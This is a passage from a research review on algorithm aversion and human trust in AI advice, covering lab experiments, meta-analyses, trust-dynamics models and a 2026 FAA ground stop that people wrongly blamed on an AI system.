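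The other reason is what people compared the algorithm with. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone past performance, and had 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of people when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and by 66% when it was their own. Part of the apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore a preference for one's own judgment. That can't be the whole explanation, because in Dietvorst's final experiment people became less likely to choose the model even when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

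People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In a further test with 671 people, Logg and colleagues explained where the advice came from. Participants who received one randomly chosen person's guess should have averaged it with their own, giving it a weight of 0.5, but they gave it 0.24. Those who received the output of an algorithm that combined 314 people's guesses should have adopted it completely, giving it a weight of 1, but they gave it 0.34. Participants therefore gave the algorithm more weight than the single person, but fell further short of the right weight for it.

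People can also underrely on an algorithm without having seen it fail. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online workers with 70 people who worked in US national security, many of whom made forecasts for a living. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. When it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the online workers, who relied on it more. Managers who see low use after an AI failure therefore need to know how much people used the system before, or they may blame the failure for existing reluctance.

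Seeing an algorithm err does not always put people off using it. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer system's advice on logic problems after seeing it make a mistake.

### Is the preference for humans fading?

Many experiments have simply tested whether people prefer AI or a human for a given task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six colleagues, combined 442 results from 163 such studies, with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) cites fraud detection as an example of a task where people tend to favor AI, and therapy and job interviews as examples where they resist it.

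People on average preferred AI when both conditions held (*d* = 0.27) and humans otherwise (*d* = −0.50), where *d* is the difference between the two average ratings in standard deviations. At these effect sizes, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human about 58% of the time when both conditions held and about 36% of the time when they didn't.

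The second figure doesn't measure how irrational people are. Someone who prefers a doctor because they think an AI is worse at diagnosis is choosing sensibly. They may also be right about the AI, in which case their choice isn't algorithm aversion.

The meta-analysis also compares preferences across situations, not before and after a failure. If its explanation is correct, though, a visible failure could have a large effect, because it can make people stop believing that the AI is more capable than humans. Losing that belief alone would turn a mild preference for AI into a stronger preference for humans.

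Two other meta-analyses suggest that general reluctance to use AI is small and changing. In *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela found an average effect of −0.21 across 440 results from 76,142 people. They describe consumers' resistance as rapidly evolving and often an artifact of how researchers study it. In *From Tools to Agents* (2025), Li, Lai and Wang combined 287 results from more than 119,000 people and found "a small, decreasing reluctance to accept AI".

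A decline across studies may partly reflect changes in the systems and tasks researchers chose. It is also weak evidence of how people react to errors, since people may now be more willing to try AI but just as quick to drop it after a mistake. Prahl's experiment is a reason to take this possibility seriously, because the programs people used most at first were also the ones they used least after bad advice.

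### Which mistakes put people off

*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, 2026) examines whether the kind of mistake matters. It defines a blatant mistake as one that even people with limited expertise confidently recognize. In its four experiments, people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make such mistakes.

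Two of the experiments compared blatant mistakes with others that were just as wrong but harder to spot. One used a predictive model for numerical estimates and the other a large language model for reasoning problems. In both, blatant mistakes made people more averse to the model. Another experiment, a direct replication of an influential earlier study, suggested that blatant mistakes had contributed to the aversion found there. The researchers' conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is still unclear how much blatant mistakes matter relative to other causes.

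This pattern could be bad for oversight. If people drop tools that make obvious mistakes and keep tools that make subtle ones, they may end up with the tools they are least able to check.

Müller-Trede and colleagues also found that participants avoided another person who made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that made the same one. Dietvorst found that people tolerated human errors, but in four of the five experiments those errors were the participants' own. In the other experiment, the human was someone else, and seeing that person's forecasts significantly lowered confidence in them. Some of the apparent leniency toward humans was therefore leniency toward oneself. That can't explain why Prahl and Van Swol's participants reacted more strongly to bad advice from a computer than from a human, since they were judging advisers rather than themselves.

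In the other 2026 study, the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people bid for the chance to earn 50 cents with an AI tool they had watched make mistakes. The computer drew a random price, and only participants who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, a participant's best bid is exactly what the chance is worth to them.

If the tool had succeeded on nine of ten diagrams and would continue at that rate, a try was worth 45 cents on average. The bids were much lower:

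| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average value of a try at that success rate | Average bid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 45 cents | 27 cents | 18 cents |
| three | 35 cents | 24 cents | 11 cents |
| five | 25 cents | 21 cents | 4 cents |

By a simple calculation, four more errors reduced the value of a try by 20 cents, but they reduced the average bid by only 6 cents, less than a third as much. Biswas and colleagues' participants also underreacted to errors.

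The bids were furthest below the tool's value when it worked best, which looks like underreliance. It isn't clear that errors caused the low bids, because every participant saw at least one error and the experiment had no error-free group for comparison. Bids may have been low from the start. The method of counting successes and failures produces the same bids if people arrived with a belief equivalent to 9 successes and 14 failures and cared only about their average winnings. After seeing ten attempts, they would bid 27, 24 and 21 cents, as the participants did.

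Participants may have firmly expected the tool to fail more often than it worked, or they may have disliked gambling or doubted their ability to write the instructions it needed. Under any of these explanations, the differences between the three groups show that participants reacted too little to errors, not too much.

Anthis and colleagues also varied whether people saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Average bids were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a questionnaire, however, errors on easy tasks lowered people's expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard ones.

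These results need not contradict the findings on blatant mistakes. Anthis and colleagues varied how hard the task was, while Müller-Trede and colleagues varied how easy the mistake was to recognize. A diagram with seven boxes is harder to draw than one with three, but a wrong link may be just as easy to see in either. Users may care more about how obvious a mistake is than about how easy the task was.

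### What laboratory choices leave out

Participants in Dietvorst's experiments had to use the model for every paid forecast or for none. A modest loss of confidence could therefore look like complete rejection, particularly when people were almost evenly split between the two options to begin with. At work, people who lose some confidence in a system can often keep using it and check it more.

The experiments also measured only a first reaction. Dietvorst's participants got no feedback during the paid round, so those who had relied on their own forecasts had no chance to discover their mistake and switch back. Overcorrection can also mean avoiding a system for too long, but a session of less than an hour can't show whether people still avoid it months later. The experiments also didn't offer people a second system after the first had erred, so they can't show whether distrust spreads to other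 systems.

A forecasting model is also a special case because its predictions are nearly always off by some amount. The model's forecasts for students were off by about 23 percentiles on average, so people saw many harmless errors of different sizes. When scan-reading software misses a bleed, it makes one clear error, a patient is injured, and the hospital may be held responsible. Real stakes could make people check the evidence more carefully before dropping a system. They could also make it reasonable to drop a system that would be worth keeping in the laboratory, if its errors do more damage than those of the people who would replace it.

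In experiments, people sometimes reject a superior algorithm after seeing it err. These experiments can't establish what share of the systems people abandon in practice were worth keeping.

The experiments also provide little evidence about oversight, because participants had to bet on either all of the model's forecasts or only their own, with no chance to find and correct the model's errors.

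## Why an AI's mistake counts for more and spreads to other systems

After receiving bad advice, participants in Prahl and Van Swol's study cut their use of a computer's advice more than their use of a human's. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, some of which imply that the stronger reaction to the computer is a mistake, and others that it is partly reasonable.

### High expectations

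One explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so a machine's errors surprise them more than a person's. Dzindolet and colleagues named this expectation the perfect automation schema in 2002, after three experiments in which nearly 275 students did a visual detection task with an automated or a human aid. The students expressed more favorable opinions of the automated aids but were more likely to neglect their help. High expectations could explain both results if they made the machine's errors stand out. But the researchers inferred the schema from these results, and varying how much people expected of the machine would have been a stronger test.

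Dietvorst's data support only a weaker version of this claim. Before seeing any forecasts, people expected the model to do better than they would themselves, but far from perfectly. People who start with a higher estimate have to lower it more to match poor results, so part of a larger drop may be justified.

A laboratory study at Delft University of Technology found the opposite of what the schema predicts. In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026), participants built structures from blocks with instructions from a teammate, who was either a humanlike robot or a person working with the experimenter. In the second round the teammate deliberately gave a wrong instruction, and later apologized, explained the mistake and promised to do better. Trust in the robot started lower than trust in the human but fell less after the mistake. After the apology, trust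 in the robot returned to its starting level, while trust in the human did not fully recover.

This result still fits the idea that trust falls most when it starts high, because trust in the human started higher. The study was small (Guo aimed to recruit 40 participants), and people may not expect the same precision from a robot with a face as from a statistical model. Trust and reliance also did not change in the same way, as the gap between people's willingness to rely on the human and on the robot widened again after the apology.

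A much larger experiment also found that people did not judge AI especially harshly. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people 24 sequences of eight results, each a success or a failure, and asked after each sequence whether they would count on the next result being a success. Everyone saw the same sequences but was told they came from an AI model, a human forecaster or dice. The difference between a good record and a poor one affected people's answers most when they thought the source was human, less when they thought it was AI, and least when they thought it was dice. Participants then learned whether they had done well or badly at the task and chose between AI and human predictions for a final round. Learning that they had done badly did not put people off AI significantly more than it put them off humans.

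But a sequence of successes and failures doesn't show how obvious each mistake was or whom it hurt. Those details may be why people react strongly to a machine's error.

### Learning, betrayal and easy mistakes

People may also react more strongly because they think an algorithm will repeat its mistake, while a person will learn from it. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2023) tested this idea in seven preregistered studies. People avoided algorithmic advice partly because they assumed that algorithms can't learn from mistakes, and evidence of learning made them more willing to use it.

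But being told that an algorithm improves with practice is a reason to expect better forecasts from it, and people may have used it more for that reason, whether or not they had been prejudiced before. The belief that machines don't learn is also sometimes true. A fixed program will usually make the same error on the same input until somebody changes it. A language model's internal settings normally stay the same between releases, even if the product keeps notes on a user's corrections. Users are then right to expect the error again in similar cases, but this gives them no reason to expect errors in very different ones.

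Betrayal aversion is the tendency to mind a loss more when it comes from something trusted to provide protection. In a 2003 experiment by Koehler and Gershoff, most people preferred an air bag that left them a 2% chance of dying in a serious crash to one that left a 1% chance plus a 0.01% chance that the air bag itself would kill them. They accepted almost twice the risk of death to avoid a small chance of being killed by the safety device. *Till Tech Do Us Part*, by Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues, applies the idea to the use of algorithms.

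Most of Dietvorst's participants who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. Beliefs about accuracy can't explain that choice, but betrayal aversion could, since participants may have felt that losing money through the model would be worse. However, people tend to judge algorithms less harshly than humans in moral terms, which weakens this explanation. Research that Longoni, Cian and Kyung review in *Algorithmic Transference* found less outrage over discrimination by an algorithm than by a person, and more forgiveness for a brand when an algorithm had caused the harm. If a sense of betrayal were the main cause of algorithm aversion, we would expect people to be angrier at algorithms than at people.

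Another possibility is that people who see a machine fail at something easy conclude that it must also fail at harder things. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this in 2006 by having people look for targets with help from an automated aid. For some participants the aid missed easy targets, while for others it erred only on difficult ones. Those who had seen easy misses trusted the aid less on difficult trials, disagreed with it more often, and performed worse. Their worse performance is unusually direct evidence of overcorrection, because it shows that distrusting the aid led them to wrong answers.

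This inference less clearly explains why a machine's errors count for more than a person's. Müller-Trede and colleagues found that blatant mistakes also put people off human advisers, and Anthis and colleagues found that bids were almost the same after errors on simple diagrams as after errors on complex ones. The inference could still help explain the difference if machines make mistakes that look absurd to people more often than humans do, such as missing a large bleed after finding several tiny ones.

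### Who usually does the job

Algorithms are also often new to jobs that people have always done. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested whether this matters in two studies with 1,199 participants. In the first, 594 people read about a test in which either an admissions officer or an algorithm had to identify the 30 students out of 100 who had failed to graduate. Either way, the test-taker missed 16 of the 30.

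The researchers also told participants that either humans or algorithms were the usual choice. They said the college had used that option for ten years, and that about 85% of colleges used it and depended on it to keep admissions running. When humans were the usual choice, participants judged the algorithm's mistakes more harshly than identical human ones. When algorithms were the usual choice, this bias shrank or disappeared. In their recommendations for the future, participants even turned against humans who had made the mistakes.

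If people are reacting to novelty, the gap should narrow in jobs where AI has become normal. But participants also had sensible reasons to keep the usual option in this scenario. A decision-maker with ten years in the job presumably has a longer record, which makes one bad test weaker evidence, and replacing something that every college depends on would be costly. The college was also fictional, so participants had nothing to lose by being lenient or harsh.

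### From one algorithm to another

Distrust can also spread from the machine that failed to other machines. Longoni and colleagues examined this in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. They use the term *algorithmic transference* for people's tendency to generalize more from one failed algorithm to another than from one person to another.

The first study used a real news story about Arkansas, which had cut the home care of a woman with cerebral palsy from 56 hours a week to 32. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely it was that an algorithm, or a person, employed by Kentucky would make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). Other studies used the same basic design:

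| Participants | Failure they read about | Rating of another algorithm | Rating of another person | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 online workers | home care hours | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| 300 people matched to the US population | British welfare payments | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| 202 people in computing and technology | false accusations of benefit fraud | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| 502 online workers | unemployment benefits | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
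| 299 people matched to the US population | disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.77 | 0.35 |
| 201 parents and expectant parents | family assistance | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| 200 online workers | consumer complaints | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |

The effect is consistent but moderate. At these effect sizes, a randomly chosen rating of the second algorithm would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the second person about 60% to 68% of the time. People who worked or had trained in technology showed the effect as much as others. In a further study of 400 people, it appeared only among those who were uneasy enough about new technology, a group that included the average participant.

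Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as more alike than humans are, much as people tend to see members of other social groups as all the same. In the study of unemployment benefits, participants rated how similar the algorithms, or the people, doing this work across the country were likely to be. The average rating was 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. In a statistical analysis, this perception accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point difference in expected errors. Scores on a 16-question test of knowledge about AI made no difference.

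An experiment with 403 people tested the cause more directly. Some participants were told that states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms share "very few similarities". Participants who weren't told this rated the second algorithm at 5.28 and the second person at 4.39. Those who were told gave ratings of 4.64 and 4.45, a difference that chance could easily produce. The message was blunt, but the result suggests that people generalized because they assumed the algorithms were alike, since a fixed dislike of algorithms should have persisted despite the message.

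Everyone who rated the second algorithm in these studies had first been told about a failure. They expected more errors from a second algorithm than from a second person, but some of that gap may reflect an existing belief that algorithms handle benefits badly. The studies therefore can't show how much a single failure raised people's estimates, or whether it raised them too much. The comparison is also a little unrealistic, since a state is unlikely to employ one person to calculate everyone's benefits.

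### Human oversight and the decision to apply

In a study of 304 people, human oversight removed the tendency to generalize more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. Some participants read that an algorithm Michigan used to calculate disability benefits had gotten most of its calculations wrong. They rated the likelihood of errors in Ohio at 5.39 if an algorithm made the final decision there, but at 4.30 if it assisted a person who did. Others read about a person's failure and rated the likelihood of errors by another person at 4.60, which was not significantly different from the 4.30 for the algorithm under oversight.

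These ratings measure how reassured people feel, which may have little to do with how well the reviewer works. If Ohio's algorithm got 40% of cases wrong and its reviewer corrected a quarter of those errors without adding any, 30% of the decisions would still be wrong. An agency could win back the public's confidence by appointing a reviewer who approves almost all of the algorithm's decisions, leaving applicants hardly better protected than before.

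People usually can't choose whether an algorithm or a person handles their claim, but they may decide not to apply. Three of the studies asked participants whether they would apply if they needed the service, on a scale where 7 meant unlikely. They were less inclined to apply after reading about an algorithm's failure than after reading about a person's, whether for disability benefits (3.15 compared with 2.63), family assistance (3.97 compared with 2.93) or consumer protection (4.36 compared with 3.56).

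Higher expected errors accounted for only about a quarter of the difference for disability benefits and 30% of it for family assistance. Most of the reluctance therefore had another cause, and it may have existed before anyone read about a failure. Participants were also only imagining that they needed help, and people who are actually short of money may apply whatever they think of the algorithm.

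If some of them do stay away, they could lose a lot, because even an error-prone system might have paid them something. But staying away is sometimes rational. One of the news stories in these studies was about a Michigan man whom the state fined $10,000 after an automated system wrongly accused him of unemployment fraud.

### When distrust should spread

Longoni and colleagues argue that government algorithms are unlikely to resemble one another, because agencies develop their own or hire various contractors. If so, a faulty calculation in Arkansas is weak evidence about the software in Kentucky, though it may be better evidence about how governments buy software. If both states sign contracts without testing the software, a failure in one is a reason to inspect the other's software.

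The argument from different suppliers is weaker for products built on a shared base model. A base model is a large, general-purpose model that one developer trains and other companies adapt for their own products, by training it further or giving it instructions and documents. Those products may share a gap in knowledge, a bad habit of reasoning or a weakness to some attack, even if they have different names and sellers. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes, which is consistent with this.

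Suppose 12 counties buy benefits chatbots from 12 companies that all use the same base model, and one chatbot miscalculates the yearly income of people who are paid every two weeks. The fault could be in the base model or in something that chatbot's company added. If investigators think there is a 60% chance it is in the base model, the other 11 counties are right to worry that their chatbots could make the same mistake.

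The counties can learn a lot by asking a second chatbot the same question. Suppose it would answer wrongly 90% of the time if the base model were at fault and 2% of the time otherwise. A wrong answer would raise the chance that the base model is at fault from 60% to about 99%, and a right answer would lower it to about 13%. Either result would matter to all the counties, because evidence about a shared base model can justify reassurance as well as alarm across many products.

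Applicants rarely know which base model a chatbot uses. Treating all AI systems as alike is crude, but people can't do much better until agencies or sellers tell them which products share a base model.

### The ground stop of November 13, 2026

People can also blame AI when no AI has failed. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on November 13, 2026, instability spread across 17 of the 22 centers where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directs en route flights. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a nationwide ground stop, which kept flights from taking off until 8:15 p.m.

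The FAA and its contractor, L3Harris, explained the nationwide ground stop differently, but neither explanation involves AI. On December 1, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House panel that the cause was a bad installation of a new router on a flawed fiber-optic line, according to Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026). The router, at a remote site in Arkansas, set off a flood of messages that overwhelmed the FAA's network. A day earlier, L3Harris had put more weight on an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent switch from copper wire to fiber had made worse.

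People had suspected AI within hours because the FAA was introducing SMART, an $875 million AI system, across the country. According to *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026), an office near Washington uses SMART to analyze flight schedules, weather forecasts and other data. The office sends recommendations to the FAA's command center, which passes them to air traffic controllers to consider.

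It was reasonable to suspect a newly introduced system on the first evening. The FAA ruled out SMART that night (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*), but an agency that has just bought an expensive system has a motive to defend it. Within two days, officials offered a more specific explanation, that a router had overwhelmed parts of the network with connection requests during the switch to fiber, though they stressed that they had not reached a final conclusion (Trapnell, 2026, *Who is L3Harris?*).

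Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on the day of the stop that there was no sign of a link to SMART. Three days later he suggested that AI could be playing a role in the stop and in other recent outages (Vasile, 2026, *Mullin*). *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that his evidence was a conversation with "one guy in the tech industry", whom he didn't name. This person theorized that AI programs that write and repair code work too fast for older systems. By the next day, Lichtenberg (2026) had presented the guess as an admission in the headline *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*.

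An anonymous guess like this is about as likely to appear whether or not AI caused an outage, so it should hardly have changed anyone's mind. It was especially weak evidence compared with an account that already named a device, a contractor and a way for the failure to spread.

Greenwood (2026), in *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop*, predicted that huge numbers of people would keep blaming AI whatever the evidence. She holds technology companies partly responsible because they have spent years telling the public how powerful and dangerous AI is. Her prediction is plausible, but she offers no survey to support it. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) shows that many people had noticed the outages, but it doesn't measure how many blamed AI.

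Greenwood also suggests that AI may have contributed indirectly. Employers may have used it as an excuse to lay off experienced staff, and fear of AI-assisted hackers may have led to rushed security updates. Withdrawing SMART would not fix either of these problems.

A month before the ground stop, House Democrats had already asked the Government Accountability Office to audit SMART, partly because frontline safety staff had received limited training and had apparently had little say in its development. The ground stop was caused by a router failure in Arkansas, so it is not evidence that SMART is either safe or unsafe.

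## How individual trust moves over time

Most of the experiments described so far recorded only one reaction per person, usually within an hour of the first mistake. They can't show whether people swing between overreliance and refusal, because that requires measuring the same people repeatedly. Studies that do this find that most people's trust changes in small steps. A minority have trust that fluctuates widely, and a somewhat larger minority have little trust to begin with.

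### A model of one person's trust

Counting successes and failures gives a standard for how much an estimate should change. With a small alteration, the same arithmetic can describe how much a person's trust actually does change. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, give each person their own starting counts of good and bad experience, *a* and *b*, and their own weights. Each success adds *w* to the good count, and each failure adds *v* to the bad one. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the model predicts:

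trust = (*a* + *sw*) / (*a* + *sw* + *b* + *fv*)

Researchers call this the Beta model, because it treats trust as a quantity with a beta distribution whose shape depends on the two counts.

Suppose someone starts with counts of 6 for successes and 4 for failures, so the model predicts trust of 60%. If every result has a weight of 1, as Bayes' rule requires, one failure lowers trust to 55% and two successes restore it. If the person gives failures a weight of 3, one failure lowers trust to 46% and five successes are needed to restore it. The model can therefore represent people whose trust recovers slowly after a failure. It represents less well people whose trust keeps rising and falling sharply, because each new result matters less as the counts grow.

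### Three kinds of user

Chung and Yang had 130 people, with an average age of 23, search 100 sites for threats with the help of drones. At each site they had ten seconds to keep a drifting circle on target with a joystick and report whether any of four photographs showed a person. They could see only one task's display at a time, and switching took half a second. An automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" at the start, so participants could accept its answer or spend time checking the photographs. After each site they learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it. Depending on the group, it was right at 62 to 70 of the 100 sites.

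The researchers then sorted participants by how much they trusted the detector on average and how far their ratings strayed from the Beta model's predictions. Three groups emerged:

| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| Typical trust rating, from 0 to 1 (geometric mean) | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Typical gap between rating and prediction | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
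| Sites where they followed the detector unchecked | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Sites where they checked the photographs | 51% | 78% | 54% |
| Joystick score (out of 1,000) | 695 | 562 | 712 |
| Detection score (out of 500) | 387 | 402 | 375 |
| Total score | 1,082 | 963 | 1,087 |

The label "Bayesian" for the largest group means only that the model fits them well. These people hardly reacted to any single error. At the group's average starting counts and weights, predicted trust starts at 64% and falls by about a third of a percentage point after a first failure.

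The disbelievers' trust didn't swing either. On the same rough calculation, it began at about 18%, and they gave a failure 15 times the weight of a success. They had also expected less of automation before the task began. Most of their distrust was there at the start, so a manager who saw only their low trust at the end might wrongly blame the detector's mistakes.

The remaining 14 participants, about one in nine, were oscillators. The researchers identified them by how badly the model predicted their ratings, which could happen for several reasons. An oscillator might react strongly to each success and failure, change their mind for unrelated reasons, or move the slider carelessly. Carelessness probably doesn't fully explain the pattern. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found the same three types among 45 people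 who searched 100 houses on a drone's advice, and the oscillators in that study were more frustrated than the Bayesian group.

It would be useful to know in advance who will oscillate. Chung and Yang compared the groups on 28 personal characteristics and found differences on seven. For example, disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and oscillators more extraverted. A decision tree based on the seven traits put 70% of people in the right group, which is no better than guessing "Bayesian" for everyone, since 91 of the 130 participants were in that group. But unlike that guess, the tree identified most of the disbelievers and oscillators it was tested on.

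### Did the oscillators oversee the detector worse?

The oscillators scored as well overall as the Bayesian group and checked the photographs about as often. Their trust fluctuated, but on average their reliance was no higher or lower than the Bayesian group's. Disbelievers checked far more often and did worse on the joystick task as a result, which lowered their total score. Their detection score was not significantly better despite the extra checking.

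The extra checking may have caught errors that the detection score doesn't reveal, because the score combined accuracy with speed. A participant who correctly reported a threat after four seconds earned 3 points instead of 5. Chung and Yang think the disbelievers were probably more accurate but slower. The published scores don't show how many of the detector's errors each group caught, which is the important number for oversight. Checking did catch some errors in all three groups, since each averaged more than 350 detection points, the most someone could have earned by always following even the most reliable version of the detector.

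The comparison between oscillators and the Bayesian group is also imprecise. With only 14 oscillators, the true difference in total score could be as much as about 90 points in either direction. The averages also don't show when the oscillators checked. If they checked mostly after a failure and relaxed after a run of successes, they could have missed errors that a steadier person would have caught. The result is therefore weak evidence for any claim about how swings in trust affect oversight.

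A single rating was a poor measure of trust in this detector, because its two signals were not equally reliable. In its least reliable version, only 8 of 44 "Danger" warnings were correct, compared with 54 of 56 "Clear" signals. The sensible approach was to believe "Clear" and check every "Danger". Someone who did this might have rated their trust as low, middling or high depending on which signal they had just seen, and so looked like an oscillator. Chung and Yang acknowledge that their model treats false alarms and missed threats alike.

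### Chatbots start with a lot of trust

The people working with drones learned after every trial whether the detector had been right, but people who ask a chatbot for advice often never find out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this difference matters in four preregistered experiments.

Participants first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. The questions were hard enough that people got only about half of them right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In some groups it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, and in others for the wrong answer in all four. Some participants learned the correct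 answer after each conversation and others didn't. In the fifth conversation the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer:

| Fifth question | With feedback, adviser right four times | With feedback, adviser wrong four times | No feedback, adviser right four times | No feedback, adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
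| one the participant was unsure about (experiments 1 and 2) | 95% | 61% | 90% | 89% |
| one the participant had answered correctly and with confidence (experiment 3) | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no clear difference. A model that had been wrong every time still persuaded people 48% of the time to give up a correct answer in which they had been about 95% confident. A model that had been right every time did so 38% of the time, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

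Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the model from the first conversation, and less when feedback exposed errors. They had expected people to start out wary and to rely on the model more once it had proved itself. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, which compared a language model with human advisers, the model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Neither figure rose significantly after four correct answers, although an exploratory comparison that accounted for whether the adviser was arguing for the truth showed some increase for the model.

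The fourth experiment also bears on whether people punish a machine's errors more than a person's. On the final question, a language model that had been right every time persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. A poor record therefore reduced the model's influence much more, though from a higher level. People reacted more sharply to the model's errors, but they did not overcorrect relative to humans, since they still followed the model at least as often as they followed a human with the same record.

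Some of these participants reacted too little. Of those who had watched the model fail all four times, 61% still took its advice on a two-answer question they were unsure about. An adviser that is always wrong on such questions is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the other answer.

Feedback also had a drawback. In the third experiment, the adviser's fifth answer was always wrong, so the 67% who followed it after four correct answers gave up the correct answer because of the adviser's good record. Those who had seen it fail were far less likely to make this mistake. Calibrating trust to a system's track record is sensible, but it leaves people exposed when the system does worse than that record.

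The conversations were short, averaging a little over a minute in the first experiment, and most participants were students. The model was also instructed to persuade them, unlike a normal chatbot. Participants couldn't stop using the adviser after bad advice, so the experiments measure how people adjust their reliance but not how often they quit.

### What users say about hallucinations

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed everyday users about hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as plausible fact. The 192 respondents were mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used language models, 68% said they had come across hallucinations themselves. Asked how this affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one.

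Few people described giving up ChatGPT. Two said they had cut back, and others had returned to ordinary search engines for facts or kept using ChatGPT with more caution. One had become suspicious but said they "still don't use ChatGPT any less". About one in ten said their trust depended on the stakes, so they might accept an answer about an everyday purchase but check one for a university essay.

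These answers suggest that people who lose a lot of trust in AI usually check its output more instead of refusing to use it, which would be a healthy response. But people may exaggerate how much they check. In this survey 38% said they always verified a model's output, while Ryser and colleagues cite another survey in which only 27% of German users verified AI output at all.

The 31% figure could be too high or too low. Some participants lost trust only when they saw an example of a hallucination in the questionnaire. But the survey can't measure how many people abandoned AI after a bad experience, because they had less reason to answer questions about using it, and the five participants who had never used a language model skipped the questions about trust.

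### How quickly trust comes back

Some of the clearest evidence that trust recovers slowly comes from a betting game. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. For each question, participants judged whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned the result.

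In a comparison group, the AI was usually correct when it was highly confident, throughout the experiment. A second group saw ten questions like that, then five on which the AI was highly confident and wrong, then 45 more like the first ten. After the five errors, the second group bet about 5 cents a question, compared with 7 cents in the comparison group, and earned about 4.0 cents a question instead of 5.2.

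By the last 20 questions, people who had seen the five errors were again judging the AI's answers almost as well as the comparison group, with 90% of their decisions correct instead of 92%. But they were still less willing to bet on their judgment, staking 5.3 cents compared with 6.8. Each bet won or lost the amount staked, so someone who is right nine times in ten would earn most by betting the full 10 cents every time. Both groups were too cautious, especially the group that had seen the errors.

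The game also varied the number of confidently wrong answers. One lowered bets by about half a cent, which could have been chance. Three lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents, while seven or nine had no greater effect than five. In another version, the AI made its confident errors only on mathematics questions or only on trivia. Bets fell by 0.9 cents on the affected kind of question and by 0.5 cents on the other, so distrust spread, but people still distinguished between the two.

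"Slow" here describes a period of about five minutes, since the whole game took under seven minutes on average and 45 of its questions came after the errors. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that strong feelings of trust or mistrust may fade when people use a system in occasional bursts, as they do a search engine. The bets also measured people's confidence in their own ability to tell when the AI was right, which isn't quite the same as trust in the AI.

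In another experiment, trust recovered readily after a bad start. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller had 87 people play the manager of a flood-protection agency. Over ten rounds, they forecast a river's water level, received a forecast from an algorithm or a human expert, and could then revise their own. The first advice was so bad that following it cost them 30% of their starting money, but all later advice was good. After the first round, people didn't turn away from the algorithm more than from the expert, and over the following rounds, use of the algorithm's advice rose more than use of the expert's.

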